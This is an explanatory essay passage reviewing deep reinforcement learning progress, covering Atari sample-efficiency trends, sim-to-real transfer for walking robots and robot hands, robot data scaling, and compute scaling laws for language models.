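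He then listed what the successes had in common: nearly unlimited experience, a simplified version of the problem, self-play, and a reward that was frequent or at least hard to cheat. The first Dota 2 bot, for instance, played only the early part of the game, one-on-one, with both sides using the same character. None of these conditions was strictly necessary, but each made learning easier.

Irpan saw no reason why reinforcement learning couldn't work with more time, and he did not predict a plateau. He named several ways the method might improve. One was to have programs learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. Another was to use reinforcement learning only as a final stage, after a program had learned most of what it needed through some other kind of training.

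### Dorner's measurements

Irpan's figure of 83 hours is from a single point in time. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) examines how fast such figures were falling. Dorner fixed a level of performance and looked up how many frames each published program had needed to reach it. Sample efficiency is 1 divided by that number, so a program that needs half as many frames is twice as efficient. Dorner recorded the best result to date at each publication and fitted an exponential curve, which allows for stretches without improvement.

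On Atari games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the level of performance. Dorner also examined continuous control, in which a program moves the joints of a simulated body, for instance to make it run. Doubling times averaged 11 months when the program received the exact positions of the joints and 5 months when it worked from images.

Programs were nevertheless practicing more than ever. The largest amount of practice per Atari game rose from 200 million frames (39 days of play) for DQN to 90 billion (more than 47 years) about five years later. Faster simulators and parallel computing made this possible. DQN took nine and a half days to train, while DeepMind's later MuZero trained on a hundred times as many frames in 12 hours. When practice was limited to 200 million frames, the best median score doubled every 23 months. Without that limit, it doubled every 12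 months, so Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress to extra practice and the rest to better algorithms and more computing per frame.

These numbers partly support the critics. Much of the published progress did come from using more play, which only simulators can readily supply. But efficiency was also improving quickly, which one would not expect if the programs had relied on brute force alone.

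The trend is less solid than the doubling times suggest. Dorner took the numbers from published training curves and could not retune the older programs, whose developers had little reason to save frames when frames were unlimited. Other researchers made Rainbow more than ten times as efficient at low amounts of practice by retuning its settings. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports a median of 206% with a twentieth of the practice that had brought the original to 231%. Gains like these may show only that people had started to care about efficiency, and there is a limit to how much tuning can improve it.

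The count also leaves out practice during development. Engineers kept changing OpenAI Five's network during its original training, and when OpenAI retrained it with the final design, the run took less than a third as long. These exponential curves also have to end. If one of Dorner's continued for another six and a half years, a simulated body would learn to walk from a single frame.

### Later programs

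Programs published since Dorner's study have kept up with the trend, as far as anyone can compare them.

| Program | Year | Result | Frames per game | Equivalent play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2017 | median of 57 games reaches human level | 18 million | 83 hours |
| Agent57 | 2020 | above human level on all 57 games | 78 billion | 41 years |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | median of 26 games reaches human level | 400,000 | 2 hours |
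| MEME | 2022 | above human level on all 57 games | 390 million | 75 days |

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) introduced MEME, which removed bottlenecks from Agent57. For example, MEME trains each of its ways of playing on all the stored experience, whereas Agent57 trained each one only on the experience it had generated. The 200-fold saving in frames is for the slowest game. For the median game the saving was 35-fold, which over two and a half years means efficiency doubling about every six months. That is faster than Dorner's trend, but it compares only two programs, and Agent57 was not designed to save frames.

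EfficientZero is one of several programs developed for Atari 100k, a test that allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) equates this with two hours of human play. Going from 18 million frames to 400,000, a 45-fold improvement, took four years, whereas Dorner's doubling times would have implied four and a half to eight years. However, the 26 games are easier than the full set. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a low limit draws researchers towards games in which the first points are easy to find, and that some of the other games may be impossible to learn from scratch in two hours.

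Many of the newer programs do what Irpan suggested. They train a network, called a world model, to predict the next state and reward, and then practise inside its predictions. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reached a mean of 156.6% on Atari 100k this way, but a median of only 71.3%. It was below the human level in at least half of the games, and a few very high scores raised the mean. In the same comparison, the best median from 2023 was 58.4%. These figures leave out programs that also search ahead before each move. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names one of those, EfficientZero's successor, as the best on the test.

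DyMoDreamer still uses a special setting for one game, Freeway. A player scores in Freeway only by getting all the way across a road, which random moves almost never achieve, so the setting makes the system's early moves less random.

World models have also worked outside Atari. In 2023 DreamerV3 became the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human players. Minecraft, a game of digging and building in an open landscape, has no score of its own, so the developers in effect added one by rewarding the program for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond.

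### New levels and new opponents

A program can learn one game very efficiently and still play the next one badly. The best-known example is the altered Breakout that Marcus cited in 2018, but Irpan describes others. In one experiment by Irpan and his colleagues, a program learned to play a small mathematical game very well against a perfect opponent, but it did worse against an opponent that made mistakes. In another experiment, researchers trained pairs of programs to play laser tag, then swapped partners between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Programs that had learned to chase and shoot their own partners no longer did so reliably with new ones.

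Rainbow showed a milder version of the same effect. Its median score fell from 223% to 153% when it started from positions taken from human play. That was still well above the human level, so the program had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves, but it depended somewhat on familiar openings.

OpenAI built Procgen, a set of 16 games in which software generates unlimited new levels, to test how well programs play levels they have not seen. In some of the games, programs needed as many as 10,000 practice levels before they did as well on new levels as on the practice ones. Variety in training therefore helps, but programs need far more of it than a person would.

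However, IMPALA, a DeepMind system from 2018, learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and practising one game seemed to improve its play on others. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a single model scored 110.4% on Atari 100k, close to the 114.2% that the same researchers measured for STORM, an earlier program. One network can evidently learn many games with little loss, but these results don't show that it can handle a game it has never practised.

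### Running out of games

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) argued that people had expected chess, then Go, then StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time a program won with skills that were useful only in that game. Ngo attributed this to networks becoming good at exactly what their training rewards. Developers can't reward a program for doing well on tasks outside its training, and they can train it on only a small part of the tasks that a generally intelligent system would have to handle.

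Ngo used the name "easy paths hypothesis" for the optimistic view that many environments would push a capable network towards general intelligence. He thought the "hard paths hypothesis" deserved more attention. It holds that such environments are rare and that most networks learn only narrow skills. The fact that humans became intelligent doesn't show which hypothesis is right, because any beings able to ask the question must have come from an environment that produced intelligence, however rare such environments are.

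In the comments on the post, a commenter objected that nobody had ever failed at Go for lack of a good Go simulator, that programs did badly on Procgen even though it could generate any number of levels, and that researchers still had plenty of unsolved tasks. Ngo conceded that the claim was weaker for the present than for the coming decades, but said the field was running out of "headline" challenges like Go and StarCraft. He suggested imagining that researchers suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power, as well as algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't know what to train on, environments would become the bottleneck unless someone worked on them first.

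The discussion took place soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, and Ngo agreed that it was evidence against his position. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, yet it could do many different things, so perhaps the environment mattered less than he had thought. He still thought it plausible that progress from training on language alone would level off before a model could reason.

### After the records

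Ngo's disagreement with the commenter helps explain why the game records ended. Once a program has beaten the world champion, a stronger one attracts little notice, and after GPT-3 ambitious researchers had something more promising to work on. According to the newsletter Turing Post, reinforcement learning research in 2025 had turned largely to reasoning in language models. The records therefore ended partly because researchers moved to other problems. Programs kept learning Atari games from less and less practice, though hardly anyone outside the field noticed, and this progress suggests that the method had not reached its limit.

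Even so, a champion Go program could not do office work, and its training method worked poorly where there was no perfect simulator. In 2018 DeepMind hoped to apply AlphaZero's techniques to protein folding, but AlphaFold, the program that eventually succeeded, learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang et al., 2025) still lists learning from less real-world practice among the field's needs.

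The game results therefore support the critics' claim that the remaining tasks were harder for this method, but not their conclusion that progress would slow. Irpan's suggestion of using reinforcement learning as a finishing stage was a better guide to what followed. AlphaGo and AlphaStar had both started by learning from human games, and developers of language models likewise pre-trained on human text before applying reinforcement learning. For that second stage, they relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can mark an answer and a failed attempt uses only computing time, much as in a game.

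## From simulated training to physical robots

Robots directly test the critics' doubts about simulators. If skills learned in a simulator carry over to physical machines, robots can get nearly unlimited practice, as Go programs do. Otherwise, they have to do all their practice on hardware that breaks, with someone standing by to pick up whatever they drop. In the time since Chelsea Finn's robots had to practise with real bottles, transfer from simulators has become good for walking but remains inconsistent for tasks done with hands.

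### Why a skill fails on a real machine

Roboticists call a trained network's rule for choosing actions its policy. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap:

performance gap = |average total reward in simulation − average total reward on the robot|

Nobody can build a perfect simulator, so the reality gap never closes. But a policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality can perform almost as well on a physical robot as in simulation.

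Much of the difficulty in moving from simulation to physical robots comes from contact. Simulators usually treat contact as a few points with a simple friction rule so that they run fast. Real materials deform under pressure, their friction changes with speed, and a held object can switch between sticking and slipping. A grip that works in the simulator may therefore drop the object in reality. Training can make this worse by rewarding policies that exploit flaws in the simulated physics.

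Other errors come from the robot's own parts. Real motors respond late and not quite in proportion to the command. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a fast-moving joint has less force than the policy requires. Simulators often add the same simple noise to every sensor reading, but a real depth camera gets less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects. Messages between components arrive late or get lost.

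Robot parts also wear out. While training a robot hand, OpenAI had to redesign the parts that kept breaking, and one change made a wrist tendon last more than three times as long. After the engineers modified the hand and its surroundings, a policy that had turned a block to an average of 18.8 target positions in a row managed only 4.0. A simulator can also put an object back in an exact position, already moving at a chosen speed, which is impossible on a physical test bench.

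### Domain randomization, step by step

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to train networks for the real world in an imperfect simulator. They trained a network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. It then located real objects to within 1.5 cm, although it had never trained on a real picture. They argued that if the simulated pictures vary enough, the network may process real ones as just another variation.

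The same idea works for physics. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which comes to five steps:

1. Build a simulator and calibrate it against the real machine.
2. Choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, mass or delay.
3. Draw new values from these ranges for each practice run.
4. Train one policy to do well on average across all the runs, often with a network that has a memory.
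5. Copy the policy to the robot without further training.

Choosing the ranges is the hard part. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the robot. If they are too wide, it learns nothing, because hardly any attempt succeeds.

### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI used domain randomization to teach a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software worked out which turns to make, and the network only had to carry them out. The network could do this in simulation by July 2017, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019). The real hand took until October 2019, because friction and elasticity were too hard to measure in such a complicated object and randomization with manually chosen ranges was not enough.

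Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe the solution, automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulated world that matches the robot as well as possible. The program then picks one quantity at random, such as the cube's mass, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the others at random from their own ranges, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it widens the range by a fixed step if the average performance is above an upper threshold, and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

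No single set of finger movements suits all these worlds, so the policy has to adjust to the one it is in. Akkaya and colleagues looked for this adjustment in 10,000 simulated trials. Turning the cube over took about 4 seconds once a trial was well under way, roughly 1.6 seconds less than on the first attempt. When the researchers wiped the network's memory halfway through, it slowed down and then recovered. A small second network could predict from the contents of the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. Randomization had therefore produced a policy that both tolerates errors and gathers information about its surroundings.

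Randomization mattered just as much for vision. A network that OpenAI trained without randomized images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

For the final test, the researchers gave each policy ten attempts on the real hand. To save labour, they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. A full scramble took 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 moves.

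| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Average moves completed | Half scrambles | Full scrambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
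| The same widest policy | cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's announcement includes the 60% and 20% success rates but not the camera-only ones. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If every move had the same chance of success, completing 43 in a row 20% of the time would require about 96% reliability per move, so the hand was better at single moves than the last column suggests.

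Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines running for months. Irpan (2019), whose scepticism about reinforcement learning had been well founded a year earlier, called the work "a neat dexterous manipulation result" and added that robot hardware is generally terrible to work with. The important point for the critics' argument is that the policy was never trained on the real hand, so an inaccurate simulator had been good enough.

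### What a 2021 review found

Solving the cube is a single task, done in a fixed cage surrounded by cameras. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) examined how far the method had got with practical work in general and listed 17 difficulties. The system may have little experience to learn from, or only old records. People may leave the goal unspecified, or it may combine conflicting aims. The surroundings may be partly hidden, change over time or respond after a delay, and the system must stay safe throughout.

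Researchers had proposed remedies for most of these difficulties, usually one at a time. Garau-Luis and colleagues found little work on combinations of them and none that tackled many at once, although even a simple combination of a few can badly reduce a policy's performance. In most of the studies, researchers had tested their remedies only in simulation, and in almost all they had ignored what happens after deployment. This supports the critics' premise that the limits come one after another, at least as a description of the field in 2021.

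The successes in the review tend to lack one of the usual difficulties. Google's Loon project used reinforcement learning to keep balloons in position, where the controller's actions don't change the wind. Facebook used it to decide when to send notifications, with millions of users supplying the data. The review also counts the Rubik's Cube hand as a successful deployment and judges that the policy almost certainly covers every situation it would meet in use. This assessment is generous, because the hand failed at least eight of its ten attempts to solve a fully scrambled cube.

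### Walking and running

Legged robots have since become the best evidence that simulated practice can carry over to physical robots. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained a humanoid entirely in simulation, with 4,096 copies practising at once on one consumer graphics card. The real robot then attempted each of six obstacles 20 times. It succeeded every time at going up stairs, going down stairs and climbing a 40 cm platform, and it crossed an 80 cm gap 19 times. It also crossed a 90 cm gap 17 times and climbed a 45 cm platform 19 times, although both were larger than any in training.

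Outdoors, it walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes, over stairs, platforms, rough ground and grassy slopes, without a reset or a misstep. It also crossed perforated flooring, movable pallets and a spiral staircase, none of which had appeared in training. Yu and colleagues give no success rates for these, and they ran all the tests themselves. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts can't rule out a true failure rate of 14%, and the outdoor walk was a single run at about 2 km/h.

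Similar results from several other robots make luck a poor explanation:

- *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) reports 37 successes in 40 attempts on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams, but no tests on rough ground outdoors.
- In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), a humanoid crossed obstacles 1 to 3 cm outside its training range in 13 of 15 attempts, and completed four of five mixed courses.
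- The robot in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) climbed stairs in ten out of ten attempts and could also run, but it had to stop and stand still before switching between its separate policies for stairs, platforms and running.

Walking is well suited to simulated training. A robot's feet mostly touch hard ground, which simulators model fairly well, and a robot that constantly corrects its balance can absorb small errors in the physics. Yu and colleagues also gave their policy only a coarse depth image of 36 by 36 pixels. As Aljalbout and colleagues explain, depth images differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do.

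Policies can fail when one of these advantages disappears, as happens on soft ground. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested policies trained with ordinary domain randomization on a humanoid robot. The policies coped with an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but the robot fell with every one of them on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Policies trained with artificial disturbances to the forces at the joints all crossed the mat. Randomization protects a robot only against the kinds of error that its designers vary in some form, so a kind they didn't anticipate can still make it fail.

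### Hands

Robot hands depend on physics that simulators simplify. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), most simulators sacrifice details such as simultaneous contacts, soft materials, changing friction and rolling for speed. As a result, policies trained in simulation don't learn to use touch well, which they need to do to turn an object within the hand.

*SimRetract* (2026) tests a useful task with some of these problems. During open surgery, a robot arm takes over a retractor, the instrument that holds tissue aside, from the surgeon's hand. After training only on simulated demonstrations, the robot grasped the instrument in 90% of 50 real attempts and held the tissue in place after the handover in 78%. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When they removed a mask that marks the instrument in the camera image, the grasping success rate fell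 by 6 percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the robot. Testing only in simulation would have greatly understated the mask's importance.

*DexSim2Real* (2026) compares tasks of different difficulty. Its method adjusts the randomization based on how realistic the simulated images look, and adds touch sensing. The table shows how much each system's success rate fell from simulation to the physical robot.

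| Task | Version | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a retractor | full system | 94% | 90% |
| Grasping a retractor | without the mask | 88% | 22% |
| Picking up and placing | ordinary randomization | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Picking up and placing | DexSim2Real | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Turning an object in the hand | ordinary randomization | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Turning an object in the hand | DexSim2Real | 81.4% | 71.2% |

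Better methods have considerably reduced the performance lost in moving from simulation to physical robots, but turning an object in the hand is still harder than picking it up in both settings. Both teams tested their own systems, and the tests of the retractor policy covered one type of job rather than the variety found in a hospital.

### Learned simulators

Engineers can also use real data to improve the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe networks that learn the difference between the simulator's predictions and a robot's recorded movements, then correct the simulator. Researchers have done this for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones and for soft robot arms. Other programs build a simulated copy of a room from photographs or video. They reproduce the room's appearance well but are worse at determining how its parts move.

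World models like those in the Atari programs are learned, so they don't need a hand-built simulator. The humanoid that succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts had a world model whose predictions gave the policy extra information, but this supplemented ordinary simulated training. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a learned model could replace a physics simulator, especially for contact. A network can learn how a wet sponge behaves only if someone has recorded enough wet sponges, so this approach still depends on the supply of real data.

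### How much robot data is enough

Developers train robot foundation models in much the same way as language models. They train one large network on recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot, and then adapt it to a particular job. The web contains trillions of words but very few records of what a robot's motors did, so people have to produce the recordings, usually by steering a robot by remote control.

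Simulation can supply some of them. *Zero-HLM* (2026) adapted one such model, GR00T N1.7, to tasks in which a humanoid walks to a table and moves objects. Trained on 100 simulated demonstrations, the model completed 43.3% of attempts, about as many as with 100 real ones. When the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the table's position or the objects, a model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations with more variety succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 23% for the one trained on 100 real demonstrations. This comparison gives simulation an advantage, because the simulated dataset was larger and designed to cover such changes. But varied data is also much easier to produce in simulation, which is the practical argument for using it. Even the 69% success rate is far below what a customer would accept.

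Researchers have begun to fit scaling laws for robot data, similar to those for text. According to the overview in *Teach and Grow* (2026), performance across many studies improves roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in data cuts the remaining failures by about the same proportion. Demonstrations with new objects or in new places often help more than further demonstrations in the same conditions. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies to throw away rubbish or fetch a drink, using demonstrations with between 1 and 16 different objects. Adding objects always improved performance, but each doubling improved it by less than the one before.

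*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that a two-armed robot folded clothes successfully 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% after 120 hours. Four times the data thus cut failures to about a quarter. If that rate had held, reaching 99% on this one task would have taken some 1,800 hours, but after 160 hours the success rate was 82%. The researchers explain that the remaining failures begin in situations that the robot gets into through its own mistakes and that skilled demonstrators never show, so a person has to watch the robot work and correct it. The tests also varied the size and colour of the clothes and the robot's position only slightly.

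Precision raises the requirement much faster. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured how many demonstrations a policy needed to insert a peg, stack blocks or roll a ball at a given success rate. The number N fits the formula

log N = a + b / (P − c)

where P is the permitted error, and a, b and c are constants for the task and the success rate (c depends only on the task). As the permitted error shrinks towards c, the data needed grows without limit. Suppose that reducing P − c from 4 mm to 2 mm takes 10 times as many demonstrations. Going from 2 mm to 1 mm then takes another 100 times as many, and going from 1 mm to half a millimetre another 10,000 times. On such a task, more data of the same kind soon stops being a practical answer, and a developer would do better to add a sense of touch or redesign the gripper.

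First-person recordings of people at work may be a cheaper source of training data. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of such recordings, showing human hands, before adapting them to a robot. Performance on the robot rose with every increase in hours and had not levelled off at 20,000. Collecting these recordings doesn't require a robot, so the supply could grow far beyond what remote control allows.

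None of these curves measures how much data a general household robot would need. Each covers a few tasks under limited variation, while a home combines thousands of tasks with conditions nobody has listed.

### Where the limit still holds

For walking on firm ground, developers have largely overcome the limit that critics described in 2018. Robots learn in an inexpensive simulator and then cross real obstacles, including some that were not in their training. Developers still have to show that the robots can do this reliably for months instead of minutes.

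A carefully designed system for picking things up now loses only a few percentage points of performance between simulation and reality, but a single design choice can still ruin the transfer, and developers find this out only when they test on the robot. Turning objects in the hand and fitting parts together precisely remain much harder, because errors in simulated contact matter most in these tasks and the need for data rises most steeply.

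The limit still applies to general work in unfamiliar homes. More simulated practice will help, but the folding robot's last failures came from its own mistakes on real cloth, and correcting those took people and working robots. People and robots have to collect that kind of data in real time, so progress is likely to be slower than it was in games, even if it never stops.

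## What each further gain costs in computing power

Unlike developers of household robots, developers of language models started with a huge supply of data. Their main expense was computing power, and researchers soon measured how much each improvement takes.

### The arithmetic of the scaling law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 14%.

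Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. With the best model size for each budget, the loss L fell as computing power C grew, along a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times. According to Epoch AI, the computing power behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes a little over eight and a half years.

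The million is a soft number. Before Kaplan and colleagues corrected for inefficient training settings, their exponent was 0.057, which would bring it down to about 190,000. The growth rate matters just as much. With an exponent of 0.05 and no improvement in algorithms, the law gives:

| Growth in computing power per year | Fall in loss per year | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.7% | 8.6 |
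| 2.5 times | 4.5% | 15 |
| 1.5 times | 2.0% | 34 |
| none | none | never |

The formula has no point at which progress stops. Each step of 11% takes ten times the computing power of the step before, whether the model is small or large, so the computing power required rises smoothly. Progress would stop only if something outside the formula stopped it, such as a company running out of money or a grid running out of power. Even without such a limit, slower growth in computing power, as in the middle rows, would produce a plateau.

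### Balancing model size and data

The law can't hold for ever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also saw a reason it might fail sooner. Their recipe put most of any extra computing power into larger models and increased the training data very slowly, so the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^24 arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models of this kind might reach their best possible performance there. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 500 times as many.

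By then developers had changed how they divided computing power between model size and training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split for a fixed computing budget. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. Given ten times the budget, the older method makes the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the schedule on which the size of the adjustments shrinks during training. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every amount of data, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

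To test the new recipe, researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher.

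A smaller model also takes less computing power to run, so a developer who expects many customers has a reason to train a small model on more text than the training budget alone would justify. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion adjustable numbers all trained on the same text. The smallest therefore had about 50 times as much text per adjustable number as the largest. A small model trained this way looks wasteful on a chart of loss against training compute, but it may save its owner money.

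Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that has a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last one shrinks as the data grows. If E makes up more than half of a model's loss, no amount of computing power can halve that loss. A developer who runs out of new text also can't get the loss below E + B/D^β, however large the model. The exact constants remain in dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on partly reconstructed data, challenges the confidence intervals reported with them.

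### Small falls in loss, new abilities

Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only 11%, but a small fall in loss can reflect a large gain in ability. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are a poor test of what a model can do. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns arithmetic, so the probability it assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. On those tokens the loss falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but averaged over all tokens it falls by only 0.0045. For a model with a loss of 2, this is a fall of about 0.2%, roughly what 5% more computing power would bring on the curve.

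If the unavoidable loss is 1.7, a model that goes from 2.0 to 1.9 has cut its total loss by only 5%, but it has removed a third of the loss it could remove. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the unavoidable loss would be the more meaningful measure. Small gains in reliability at each step also multiply over a long task, as in the earlier calculation.

Lower loss doesn't guarantee useful abilities, since a model could also lower its loss by learning more surnames. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to check whether lower loss meant better results on language tasks, and Marcus raised the same objection two years later. Although the curve can predict the loss of a model ten times the size, it can't by itself predict what that model will be able to do.

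### ImageNet and the ninth power

The most detailed warning about the computing power needed for further gains came from outside the language-model companies. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, translation and two other language tasks.

If a very flexible network has to grow in proportion to its number of training examples, n, and every example has to pass through the whole network, the computing power needed grows as n². In statistical theory, error falls at best as 1/√n, so halving the error takes at least 4 times the examples and 16 times the computing power. In general, the theoretical minimum for computing power grows as the fourth power of performance, defined as 1 divided by the error.

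Actual progress on ImageNet had taken far more computing power. Computing power had grown as the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9 for the exponent. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^9, or 512, times the computing power, and the interval gives a range from 128 to about 15,000 times. Computing power accounted for only 43% of the variation in error rates, so much of the difference between systems came from other factors. Thompson and colleagues found the gap between the fourth power and the ninth somewhat encouraging because it left room for much more efficient methods.

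The best system at the time misclassified 11.5% of the pictures. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching an error rate of 5% would take 100,000 times as much computing power, or about 10^28 operations, and cost $100 billion. That factor matches a higher exponent of about 14, which they got from a rougher measure of computing power, the hardware's capacity multiplied by the time it ran. An exponent of 9 would have given a factor of about 1,800. Another curve fitted the data about as well but put the cost at $10^19, a hundred million times as much, so the projection is a poor guide to the actual cost.

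The researchers meant the figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. No known training run has come near 10^28 operations. Grok 4's used a twentieth of that, and it produced a language model. Even spending on that scale might not settle the question, since faulty labels may make a 5% error rate impossible to reach.

The paper concluded more broadly that computing limits would soon constrain deep learning in many applications, and that important milestones would be out of reach unless methods changed. By its figures, the computing power used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019, mostly because people ran more machines for longer. The paper called this trend unsustainable, and growth has since slowed to about fivefold a year, although the two figures cover different sets of models. But several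 more years of fivefold growth is far from the constraint the paper predicted.

### Budgets since 2022

The 2022 "noob gains" essay ruled out another thousandfold increase in model size because of the cost. Developers now use much of their extra computing power to train on more data, so the total number of operations is a fairer test of that claim than model size.

Of the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed that March, Megatron-Turing NLG used the most training compute, about 8.6 × 10^23 operations judging by its size and data. Grok 4 used about 580 times as much. At fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years, so training runs that stayed on trend would have passed that mark around the middle of 2026, though Epoch AI lists none that large. The forecast was wrong about the scale of growth, even though a thousandfold increase is unconfirmed.

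It was also wrong about what companies would spend. In 2019 Pesenti had said that nobody could afford an experiment costing nine or ten figures. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include spending on research and on answering customers, so they don't show that any single training run has cost billions.

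Computing power grew faster than the budgets needed to buy it. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every 13 months, so computing power per dollar rose by about a third each year. At that rate, a company that wants five times the computing power every year still has to spend nearly four times as much.

Developers have also trained models for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to these longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a company that starts a very long one commits itself to the chips and methods available at the start, and a rival that waits can use better ones and finish first. Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow the growth in compute after 2027, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

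### How much better algorithms save

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this requirement halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual computing power, this is equivalent to fourteenfold annual growth with unchanged algorithms. It shortens the time needed to halve the loss from 8.6 years to about 5.

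The speed of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Across the ten statistical models that performed best in the study, the 95% confidence interval for the time better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed for a given result runs from 1.5 to 17.6 months. That is equivalent to cutting the computing power needed by a factor of between 256 and 1.6 a year. Whitfill and colleagues, using a different method, estimate a factor of about 3.5 a year. For ImageNet, Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth ten times the computing power, or a factor of about 2.2 a year.

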